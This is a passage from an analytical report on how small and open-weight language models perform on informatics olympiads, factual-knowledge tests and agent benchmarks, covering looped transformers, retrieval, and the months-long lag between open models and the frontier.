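This scored 446.75 points, just above the gold cutoff of 438.3. Picking submissions at random from the same programs scored 300.10, and picking those with the longest reasoning, the rule DeepSeek had used for Speciale, scored 277.36. Within a cluster, however, using length to choose the representative scored 40 points more than choosing at random. The run used about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and about the same number to rank them.

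Five months later, Cascade 2 passed the same cutoff with a quarter of the parameters. Yang and colleagues' method gave the model more feedback. Before each new round of programs for a subtask, the model received its failed submissions with the judge's verdicts, along with accepted programs for other subtasks of the same problem. It scored 439.28 points, with full marks on two problems but only 39 and 28.75 points on its weakest two. The model passed 86 points within five rounds on a problem that asked for a heuristic, a program that finds good solutions without guaranteeing the best one.

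The gold did not depend on luck alone. Although another run could easily lose the one-point margin, the score rose to 507.66 when the model could write up to 5,000 programs. A more serious doubt is whether the method follows the contest rules. Yang and colleagues state that it does, but they don't explain how up to 50 rounds on each subtask fit within the limit of 50 submissions for a whole problem.

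At the ICPC World Finals, Cascade 2 solved 10 of 12 problems, one more than it needed for gold. It solved eight of the 10 with no more than 100 submissions each.

### The same method at 30 and 550 billion parameters

The September 2026 study by Ficek and colleagues comes closest to a controlled comparison of model sizes. They trained two contest models, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC (30B-A3B) and Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC (550B-A55B), using the same collection of 22,000 problems, and tested both with the same software, alongside eight other open-weight models. All scores below are for single answers.

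| | IOI 2025 (points of 600) | ICPC 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 130 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 223 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 244 | 45.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 245 | 32.0 | 58.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 273 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| **Nano-CC** | **291** | **51.0** | **71.6** |
| **Ultra-CC** | **304** | **57.4** | **74.5** |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 332 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
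| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 341 | 69.6 | 78.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 396 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

No model in the table comes within 40 points of the IOI gold cutoff with one answer. The two specialised models are 13 points apart, although one is 18 times the size of the other.

Nano-CC started as Nemotron 3 Nano, which scored 130 points. Fine-tuning on solutions by DeepSeek V4 Flash raised the score to 280, and reinforcement learning added another 11. As with the small mathematics models, most of the improvement came from imitating a larger model. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning raised the score only from 130 to about 149 in 30 steps.

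Ficek and colleagues suggest two reasons why reinforcement learning had little effect. The model learned nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts succeeded or all failed, and each attempt received only one reward, even though it could be up to 255,000 tokens long.

Nano-CC beat its teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on LiveCodeBench Pro but trailed it on the two contests. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade*, the predecessor of Cascade 2, reports an earlier case of a student beating its teacher. After reinforcement learning, its 14-billion-parameter model outscored its teacher, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528, on LiveCodeBench and reached a silver-medal score at the 2025 IOI. NVIDIA's model page *Nemotron Cascade 8B Thinking* reports that the 8-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench scores are comparable to those of DeepSeek-R1-0528.

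The comparison between Nano-CC and Ultra-CC isn't fully controlled, because the small model received much more contest training. Nano-CC trained on 1.2 million example solutions three times, while Ultra-CC trained on 478,000 once, which makes Nano-CC's total about 7.5 times as large. Only Nano-CC had reinforcement learning on contest problems, which would have cost too much for the larger model. But Ultra-CC started from a much stronger checkpoint. With equal contest training, the gap between their single-answer scores would probably be wider than 13 points.

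A later experiment supports this. Replacing DeepSeek V4 Flash with GLM 5.2 as Ultra-CC's teacher raised its single-answer score from 304 to about 356 points. That gain is four times the difference between Nano-CC and Ultra-CC. Ficek and colleagues report no small model trained on GLM 5.2's solutions, so we don't know whether Nano-CC would have gained as much.

### GenCorrect

To raise the scores further, Ficek and colleagues developed GenCorrect, which divides the 50 submissions for each IOI problem into five rounds of ten.

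1. **Generation.** The model writes up to 200 programs. In the first round it sees only the problem, and its instructions are to choose one subtask and concentrate on that.
2. **Selection.** The system discards programs that don't compile and picks ten that differ as much as possible. It starts with one program and keeps adding the one that is least similar to its nearest match among those already chosen. In symbols, the next choice is the program *c* that maximises min(1 − sim(*c*, *z*)), where *z* runs over the programs chosen so far and sim measures the overlap between two pieces of code. Every other program then joins the group of the chosen program it most resembles. The system submits one program from each group, preferring those that look complete.
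3. **Feedback.** The judge returns the points for each subtask. The system keeps the best score so far on each one.
4. **Refinement.** In the next round, the model also sees those best scores and a few earlier programs. One is the round's highest scorer, and the others include a program that addresses the largest remaining gap. The model picks a subtask that is still unsolved and tries again.

Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. If one program solves the first subtask in round one and another solves the second, the model already has 50 points. From round two on, it can use all its attempts on the third. Selecting different programs matters because ten copies of the same wrong idea would use up a fifth of the allowed attempts and reveal very little.

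| | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025, single answer | 291 | 304 |
| IOI 2025, best parts of 200 answers | 461 | 505 |
| IOI 2025, GenCorrect after round 1 | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| IOI 2025, GenCorrect after round 5 | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| ICPC 2025, problems solved after round 1 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| ICPC 2025, highest average in later rounds | 9.4 | 9.6 |

Ultra-CC passed the IOI gold cutoff after three rounds and Nano-CC after four. Between the first and fifth rounds, Ultra-CC gained 158 points and Nano-CC gained 108. Ficek and colleagues conclude that Ultra-CC produces a better pool of programs and uses feedback better.

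The evidence for the better pool is good, since taking the best parts of 200 answers, with no limit on submissions, widens the gap between the models from 13 points to 44. The evidence for better use of feedback is weaker, because Ultra-CC's first round was unusually poor. It scored 344 points when the best parts of 200 answers were worth about 505, so the ten selected programs must have left out many ideas that would have scored. Later rounds gave it more chances to submit those ideas. Its score after all five rounds was still no higher than 505, so refinement may not have helped it solve anything that plain repetition would have missed.

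Each average comes from five runs. If those runs varied as much as five similar runs on the 2026 problems did, the final gap of 34 points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The first-round gap of 17 points in the other direction could easily be chance.

At the ICPC, both models stopped improving after two or three rounds, perhaps because a pass-or-fail verdict gives them much less information than points for each subtask do.

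How much a model gains from extra attempts depends on more than its size. In 2025 tests by Samadi and colleagues, Qwen3-235B-A22B did better than gpt-oss-20b with few attempts, but improved more slowly as the number of attempts rose to 5,000. With long enough answers and enough attempts, the model with 20 billion parameters overtook the one with 235 billion. Qwen's results stopped improving once the limit on answer length reached about 48,000 tokens, while the gpt-oss models continued to benefit from longer answers.

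Even with equal numbers of attempts, the two models also use very different amounts of computing. Ultra-CC uses about 18 times as much per token as Nano-CC, so the small model could write about 18 programs with the computing the large model needs for one. Ficek and colleagues did not compare the models at equal computing. The nearest comparison is with Cascade 2, which scored 507.66 points to Ultra-CC's 502. If that run used 5,000 programs for every subtask, it took 195,000 programs, against 6,000 for Ultra-CC. With answers of equal length, that would be a little under twice Ultra-CC's computing. The two teams used different search methods, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a small model can make up most of the difference on this contest by trying more often.

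With GenCorrect, small models need far fewer programs for such a search. Nano-CC passed the gold cutoff by 30 points with at most 6,000 programs, while Cascade 2 was allowed up to 78,000 to score its 439 points. Both methods still depend on the official judge's feedback, and someone using the same model to write ordinary software would have to supply the tests.

### The 2026 IOI

For the IOI in August 2026, the team used only the larger model. The three main changes to the system were training Ultra-CC on GLM 5.2's solutions, running it at 4 bits per parameter, and generating 1,000 programs per problem in the last round instead of 200. To choose ten of those 1,000, the system ran the programs on inputs the model had generated and ranked them with a scoring script the model had written.

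The system worked during the contest, in the same two five-hour sessions as the contestants. It had no internet access and could submit one program per minute, up to 50 per problem. It scored 535.4 out of 600, well above the gold cutoff of 361.12. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) also reports. Ficek and colleagues believe this is the first time an AI system has beaten every human on a set of IOI problems. In 2025, OpenAI's unreleased system scored 533.29, which would have placed it sixth, while the winner scored 591.23.

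The organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. The computing was also far from equal, since the system used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips at once. If all of them had run throughout both sessions, the total would have been 7,600 GPU-hours.

After the contest, the team ran standard GenCorrect on the same problems five times, without the changes to the last round. The runs averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls inside that range, so the special preparations may have added little. The lowest run would have finished just behind Xu, but all five would have cleared the gold cutoff by more than 130 points.

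This is the best evidence that an open-weight model's programming ability carries over to unseen contests, because the problems were new. It is not direct evidence about small models, since Ficek and colleagues report no 2026 score for Nano-CC. Nano-CC's 2025 scores are weaker evidence despite the team's filtering, because its teacher model came out in 2026 and could have learned from the 2025 problems.

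### Conflicting measurements of Cascade 2

Yang and colleagues rate Cascade 2 about level with gpt-oss-120b. On LiveCodeBench v6, they report 87.2% for Cascade 2 and 87.0% for gpt-oss-120b, and they give both models a Codeforces rating of 2,320. On LiveCodeBench Pro, their widest gap at any difficulty level is 3.5 points. But Ficek and colleagues found a 20.8-point gap on that benchmark, with Cascade 2 at 45.6% and gpt-oss-120b at 66.4%. Both teams work at NVIDIA and tested the same published models.

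The equal Codeforces ratings are weak evidence that the models are equally strong. Yang and colleagues estimated them by simulating 40 contests from the first half of 2025, with up to eight submissions per problem. Many of the contests were second-division rounds, which are meant for weaker contestants and limit how high a rating can go. In one, Cascade 2 would have placed first among 18,823 people but received a rating of only 2,198. Including such rounds in the average brings the ratings of strong models closer together.

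Ficek and colleagues don't state which LiveCodeBench Pro problems they used. A different mix of the first study's easy and hard problems can't explain the 20-point gap, because Cascade 2 never trails by more than 3.5 points at any difficulty level in that study.

The percentages in the first study are consistent with 186 easy, 117 medium and 30 hard problems, and these counts can be used to calculate each model's overall score.

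| | Yang and colleagues, calculated overall score | Ficek and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 34% | 17.6% | −16 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 61% | 45.6% | −15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 66.4% | +4 |

The two Nemotron models, which share a pre-trained network, both lost about 15 points, while gpt-oss-120b gained a few. The cause therefore probably affects both Nemotron models and is unlikely to be something Yang and colleagues did only for their own model, such as choosing favourable settings for it.

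One possible explanation for the 15-point loss is the programming language. Cascade 2 was trained on 3.2 million solutions in Python and only 1 million in C++, and its IOI instructions specified Python. The prompts that Ficek and colleagues published specify C++. But a change of language would be an unusual cause of so large a loss. In *Multi-LCB*, gpt-oss-120b scores one point higher in C++ than in Python, and a 30B-A3B version of Qwen3 scores three points higher. Those models were trained differently from the Nemotron models, so language could still explain the loss.

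Different limits on answer length could also help explain the difference in scores. Yang and colleagues allowed at least 128,000 tokens, while the second study doesn't give its limit for LiveCodeBench Pro. A lower limit would cut off models that reason at length. Contamination may contribute too, if the second study used newer problems. The network shared by the Nemotron models dates from late 2025 and may have been trained on problems published earlier that year, which would have raised their scores in the first study.

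None of these explanations fits the contest results well. Ficek and colleagues also ran the 2025 IOI and ICPC problems themselves, and on these, which are newer than the problems in the first study, Cascade 2 trails gpt-oss-120b by less than four percentage points. If C++, short answers or new problems were the cause, the gap should appear there too. This suggests the cause is specific to how the second study ran LiveCodeBench Pro. However, the two contests have only 18 problems in total, so the true gap could be larger.

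Cascade 2 is probably somewhat weaker than gpt-oss-120b at contest programming, but by an unknown amount. Running both models on one named set of problems, in both languages and with the same length limit, would answer most of the question. The broader claim that a 30B-A3B model can match gpt-oss-120b no longer depends on Cascade 2, because Nano-CC beat gpt-oss-120b on all three tests in the study by Ficek and colleagues.

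## What still depends on size: facts, long tasks and computing per token

Olympiad problems suit small models unusually well. The problem statement contains almost everything a solver needs apart from standard theorems and algorithms, and the answer is a single proof or program. Most other work needs facts that aren't in the question, or a long series of actions that build on one another. Contest scores are a poor guide to how well a small model does on either kind of work.

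### Facts take up space

A model can't derive the year a particular museum opened from a few principles, as it can a proof, so it has to look the year up or have it stored in its parameters. If the year could be anything from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and specifying one takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits, however well the model is trained.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI, cites earlier experiments suggesting that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A 30-billion-parameter model could therefore hold at most about 15 gigabytes of facts, even if it used none of its parameters for grammar or reasoning. The limit for a 671-billion-parameter model is 22 times as high.

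To measure models' factual knowledge, Bojie Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. A question's tier depends on which of six reference models, ranging from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered it correctly. For example, the third tier holds questions that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got right but a 7-billion-parameter one didn't, and the seventh holds questions that all six models got wrong. Typical hard questions ask for the founding year of a little-known institution, or for an obscure computer scientist's research field and one of their papers.

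Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. On that trend, a 671-billion-parameter model would score about 21 points higher than a 30-billion-parameter one.

The next question was whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. For 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Bojie Li fitted

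score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(*N*) + β₂ × months

where *N* is the number of parameters and the last term counts the months to each model's release from a fixed date. The size coefficient β₁ came out at about 0.15. If knowledge per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, as the Densing Law found for other abilities, β₂ would be 0.15 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5, or about 0.0129. That is 15 percentage points a year. The measured value was 0.0013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

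The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so the data don't rule out slow progress. But even at the upper end, knowledge per parameter would take more than 13 months to double. In the same kind of analysis, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA, which tests only factual recall.

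The study should be read with caution, and its estimates for closed models are not reliable. Its author has acknowledged that AI agents generated the first version, including the code and data, in about four days. Sturgeon and Chan (2026) repeated the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

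The trend over time stayed flat in every check, including adjustments for developer and model family. A change in how often models decline to answer is also unlikely to explain it, because the trend is flat whether or not the scoring rewards a model for admitting ignorance. The first version did so by subtracting points for wrong answers, while the revised version gives zero for both wrong answers and refusals.

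Longer reasoning doesn't help much either. In 30 comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning before answering, reasoning raised the score by an average of 2.3 points, and the benefit disappeared in the most obscure tier. The test-time scaling that took small models from bronze to gold can help a model retrieve a fact it learned weakly, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

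### Total and active parameters

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict knowledge better than active ones. Among the 41 MoE models in Bojie Li's sample, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. This makes sense if facts are spread across them all, because the router can select the experts that hold the relevant fact. The two effects are hard to separate fully because total and active parameters usually rise together. Still, a 30B-A3B model probably stores about as much knowledge as other 30-billion-parameter models and much more than a 3-billion-parameter one.

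Nakamura and colleagues trained MoE models on a fixed computing budget and varied the numbers of total and active parameters. Scores on tests of memorised knowledge kept rising with total parameters, while scores on reasoning tests levelled off and sometimes fell. Reinforcement learning and extra computing at test time did not change this. Adding experts without using more of them per token therefore seems to give a model more knowledge but not necessarily better reasoning.

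Two models from the American company Thinking Machines fit the finding that factual knowledge still depends on size. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measured factual accuracy of 40% for Inkling and 31% for its smaller sibling, Inkling Small. On a test of professional work tasks, the smaller model scored slightly higher.

### What the contest models are bad at

Nemotron-Cascade 2 is about the same size as Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so comparing them shows what NVIDIA left out by emphasizing contests. The table uses figures from Yang and colleagues. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether it can complete tasks on a computer's command line, and AA-LCR tests whether it can answer questions about long documents.

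| Score (%) | Cascade 2 (30B-A3B) | Qwen3.5 (35B-A3B) | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B-A3B) | Nemotron 3 Super (120B-A12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 79.3 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 77.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 76.1 | 84.2 | 73.0 | 79.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.2 | 69.2 | 38.8 | 60.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.1 | 40.5 | 8.5 | 31.0 |
| AA-LCR | 39.1 | 58.5 | 35.9 | 58.3 |

Cascade 2 is better than Qwen at finding olympiad answers but completes only about half as many command-line tasks. The gap may be partly due to the software around the models, because the Qwen scores on the two agent benchmarks appear to be Alibaba's own.

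Contest training does not seem to have damaged the model's other abilities, since Nemotron 3 Nano, which shares Cascade 2's pre-trained network, scores lower in every row. The main drawback of specialisation here is that NVIDIA could have spent more of the training on other skills. Yang and colleagues similarly attribute the weak results to too little knowledge in pre-training and too little reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

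The table also shows that size alone doesn't determine how well a model handles long tasks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B beats the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super on both agent benchmarks. But larger models with good agent training did better. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, a much larger open-weight model, scored 57.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 16 points more than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

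### Long tasks at the end of 2026

Small models improved quickly at agent tasks during the year. In November, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 26.4 billion parameters that needs about 20 GB of memory. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model completed 48.2% of the programming tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, more than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion total parameters.

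The Intelligence Index, an independent measure by Artificial Analysis, combines many tests, including several of agent work. Inkling 2 Mini scores 20, while GPT-6 Luna, a closed model that costs about a quarter as much per task, scores 28, according to *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The much larger Inkling 2 Small scores 31.

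In figures from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the two generations of the Small model show how differently agent skills and knowledge respond to better training.

| | Inkling Small (July) | Inkling 2 Small (November) |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA, agent tasks | 5% | 46% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, programming | 5% | 25% |
| AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy | 32% | 34% |
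| Output tokens per index task | 37,000 | 150,000 |

In just over three months, the agent score rose ninefold while factual accuracy hardly changed. Some of the agent gain comes from more computing, because the new model writes four times as much text per task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the hardest tests, Inkling 2 Small still scores only 13%, compared with 30% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a medium reasoning setting.

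It is hard to say exactly how much small models have caught up since March, because developers have moved to harder benchmarks. A score of 40% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 can't be compared with one on version 4.0. The available results suggest that small models do worse on long tasks largely because of their training, which developers can improve, and worse on facts because they can store less.

### Running the same layers again

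A model can do more computing per token without storing more parameters. A looped transformer does this by running some of its layers more than once for each token. The second pass starts from the output of the first.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, applied this to a 20B-A2B model called Loopie. Each of its 27 layers runs twice in a row before the next one starts, which makes 54 layer passes per token. Earlier looped models usually ran the entire stack of layers before repeating it. In tests on a 6-billion-parameter model, repeating the whole stack was slightly better at first, but repeating each layer was better after about 1.2 trillion tokens of training.

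Looping also increases the computing needed for training. If every layer runs twice, each token takes about twice as much computing as in an unlooped model with the same number of parameters. The developer could have used that computing to train a larger ordinary model, so Gao and colleagues trained one for comparison, a 30B-A3B model with 48 layers and a design like Qwen3's. They trained both models on 800 billion tokens, with the same hardware and nearly the same time per training step. Loopie's average score on eight benchmarks was lower than the ordinary model's until about 600 billion tokens and stayed higher after that.

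The comparison matched training time but not the number of operations. Because Loopie stores fewer layers, it needs less memory for intermediate results during training, so each chip can process twice as many sequences at once and works more efficiently. The team used the time saved to make the layers wider and add three more. It estimates that the main part of the network does 1.42 times as many operations per token as the ordinary model. Running Loopie would therefore require storing a third fewer parameters but doing roughly 40% more computing per token.

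Gao and colleagues also trained four smaller pairs of models, with 0.15 to 1 billion active parameters in the ordinary versions, and the looped model did better each time. They also removed the layer loops from the 6-billion-parameter model, and its average score fell. However, they describe the comparison model in one place as having no loops and in another as keeping the same computing budget, so it isn't clear whether the loops helped by adding computation or by arranging it better.

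The eight benchmarks mostly test common sense and general knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Results on harder mathematics are available only for the finished model, after reasoning training.

| Score (%) | Loopie (20B-A2B) | Cascade 2 (30B-A3B) | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B-A3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 85.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 83.8 | 91.3 | 74.2 |
| AMC | 94.2 | 93.6 | 91.8 |
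| OlympiadBench | 80.5 | 88.6 | 76.7 |

Loopie beats Nano on all four tests and trails Cascade 2 on three. It was pre-trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, compared with 25 trillion for the two NVIDIA models. But the three models differ in too many ways to tell from the table how much looping contributed. The scores may also depend heavily on test settings, since Yang and colleagues report 89.1% for Nano on the 2025 AIME, 15 points more than Gao and colleagues measured. Loopie has no published score on olympiad proofs, so there is no evidence yet that a looped model of this size can win gold.

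More loops bring diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found the largest benefit from the second pass and stopped there. In *Looping Beyond Twice*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) identified two causes in MoE models. The numbers passed from layer to layer grow with every loop, which makes training unstable, and the router tends to send tokens to the same experts each time, so later passes repeat much of the earlier work.

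The LOOM design scales down what each layer adds and mixes the original token back in at the start of every loop. It also gives each loop its own router and carries forward a running average of earlier results. With roughly equal computing, a 700-million-parameter model did best with five loops. Its perplexity fell from 18.36 to 16.54, but its average accuracy on downstream tests rose only from 38.8% to 39.5%. When computing grew with the number of loops, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.4% to 47.7% with nine loops. Most of the accuracy gain seems to require extra computing, and nobody has shown that the method works as well at 30 billion parameters.

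Inkling 2 Mini is the best evidence that looping is useful in a finished model. Half of its 24 layers run three times for each token. It uses 3.4 billion different parameters per token, but the repeats bring its computing per token up to that of a model with 5.4 billion active parameters. It still matches the dense model Qwen3.8 27B on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis estimates that Qwen3.8 27B uses 2.8 times as much computing per task, although its published parameter and token counts for the two models imply about 3.6 times as much.

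Thinking Machines also trained a research model that can run with different numbers of loops, which changes the computing per token while the stored parameters stay the same. Going from one loop to three raised the length of task the model could do without writing out any reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds of human working time. It also improved scores on long documents, but not on four tests of factual knowledge. This agrees with Bojie Li's results and gives a more direct reason to think that computing per token can improve reasoning but can't replace stored facts.

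### Looking facts up

A small model doesn't need to store a fact it can look up. Thinking Machines argues that Inkling 2 Mini makes up for its limited knowledge this way, and reports that the model leads open-weight models of similar size on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, two tests of finding information online. This is a good solution for isolated facts. Bojie Li took most of the hard questions from public databases, so a model with access to those databases could answer many of them.

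However, a model has to recognise that it doesn't know something before it has a reason to search. When Google's smaller Gemma models didn't know the answer to a question in the fifth to seventh tiers, they gave a wrong answer 89 to 97% of the time instead of declining. Training can reduce this problem. Inkling 2 Small tried to answer only 53% of the AA-Omniscience questions, compared with 77% for its predecessor, but still got slightly more of the questions right.

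The model also has to work out what to search for. This is easy when the question is about a named museum's founding year. It is much harder when a program fails for an unknown reason or a proof needs a lemma from another field, because the model must identify the right concept before it can look it up. A larger store of knowledge probably helps most in these cases.

After searching, the model has to read and use what it finds. Cascade 2 scored 39.1% on questions about long documents, nearly 20 points below Qwen, which suggests that a contest model would be bad at this even with a perfect search engine. Retrieved facts can also be wrong. When Bojie Li checked obscure entries in the public database Wikidata against other web sources, about 95% of founding years were correct, but only 25% of headquarters locations were. The wrong locations were often out of date. These figures are rough because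 they come from only about 120 checks.

Search takes time and adds text that the model must process, and a model running offline can search only the documents its user has saved. Each question in tests such as BrowseComp has a single hard-to-find answer, so these tests don't measure whether search can replace the many connected facts that a specialist, such as a biologist, uses from memory.

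## From frontier to home computer: the delay in months and the running time

How quickly a capability spreads depends partly on the lag, the time between the first model to reach a score and the first model of a given kind (such as open-weight, or small enough for a home computer) to match it. Running time also matters, because a small model that needs thousands of attempts may take weeks on a home computer. Published lags range from about one month to more than a year, mostly because they were measured with different models and tests.

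### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models for a single gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It first calculated how large a model such a card can hold, assuming 4-bit quantisation at 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 GiB for the model's record of an 8,000-token text, and 2 GiB for other software (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). The limit was about 27 billion parameters for NVIDIA's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB.

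Epoch AI then took the best models that fit at each date and drew a straight line through their scores over time. It did the same for the best models of any kind and measured the average distance between the two lines in months.

| Measure | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
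| LM Arena, users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 |

The first three results are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. LM Arena, the only measure based on users' preferences, gives the longest lag. Perhaps developers find it easier to tune a small model for a fixed set of questions than for whatever users ask. Epoch AI warns that such tuning is more likely in small open models, so the real lag may be somewhat longer than its estimate. But the lag on LM Arena was shrinking, since small models' ratings were rising by 125 points a year and the leading models' by 80.

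### Open models of any size

Epoch AI's estimates for larger open models use its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, the index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. In its simplest form, the predicted score is

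score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *k* its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a larger *k* means that the benchmark separates models of similar capability more sharply. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. They scored 7 points lower on average.

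For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at four months and 8 points. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, meaning that the open model beat it in at least 5% of randomly resampled sets of scores. This rule is generous, and requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher increases the lag to six months. The change from three months to four is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

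The scores Epoch AI published with this estimate also allow a rough update for small models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in February 2026, scores 144.9. That is between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released 12 months earlier, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released 10 months earlier. A lag of 10 to 12 months, compared with six for open models of any size under the strict rule, suggests that having to fit on a gaming card adds roughly five months. Each score is uncertain by several points, so this could easily be wrong by a few months.

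### Public and private tests

Contamination is less likely on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), from the WeirdML benchmark team, therefore checks the usual estimates by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, using about 110 data points.

For most benchmarks, the team set thresholds at every five percentage points. The lag is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The team discarded a threshold if the benchmark's results probably left out the model that would have crossed it first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the team overruled some of them.

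Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. If the private benchmarks are accurate, the public ones understate the gap by almost half. The team suspects that the lag is even longer on real work, because developers also train on the kinds of tasks that are easy to turn into benchmarks.

Problems with the data could make the gap on private benchmarks look too large. To keep the questions secret, evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes the answers worse. OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. Testing closed models on ARC-AGI, another private benchmark, also sends its questions through the developers' own servers.

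The 8 to 10 months are also not directly comparable with Epoch AI's figures. When an open model makes a large jump, it crosses several thresholds at once, and the method counts even the oldest of them. By this method, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, closed a ten-month gap on one benchmark, although the model was less than ten months behind. The difference between public and private tests is more reliable than either lag because the team measured both in the same way.

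### Why some trends point to zero

Open models seem to be catching up on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matches each record-setting open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score. The lag between them peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and fell to 3.4 months by June 2026. The WeirdML team found the opposite trend, with the gap smallest in January 2025 and growing since.

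The choice of tests probably explains much of this. According to scaling01, tests of agents and short programming tasks make up 58% of the index. Open developers have improved quickly at both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning. Dborin (2026) extended the trend on the same index until the lag reached zero, which gave the date in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis, he found that the average lag had stayed almost constant, at just under five months.

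The predicted date has now passed. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

A single model's lag can also differ widely between indexes. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI.

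The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025, that gap had been 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a similar result for GLM-5.3 using a cyber version of the ECI. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 are far too large for a home computer, so models that fit on one are probably further behind.

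### Looking back and looking ahead

All these estimates are backward-looking. They measure how much earlier closed models reached the level of a given open model. A forward-looking lag is the time until an open model matches today's best closed model. It matters more for misuse, because it is the time defenders have between seeing a new capability and facing attackers who can download it. It is also less certain, because it is a forecast.

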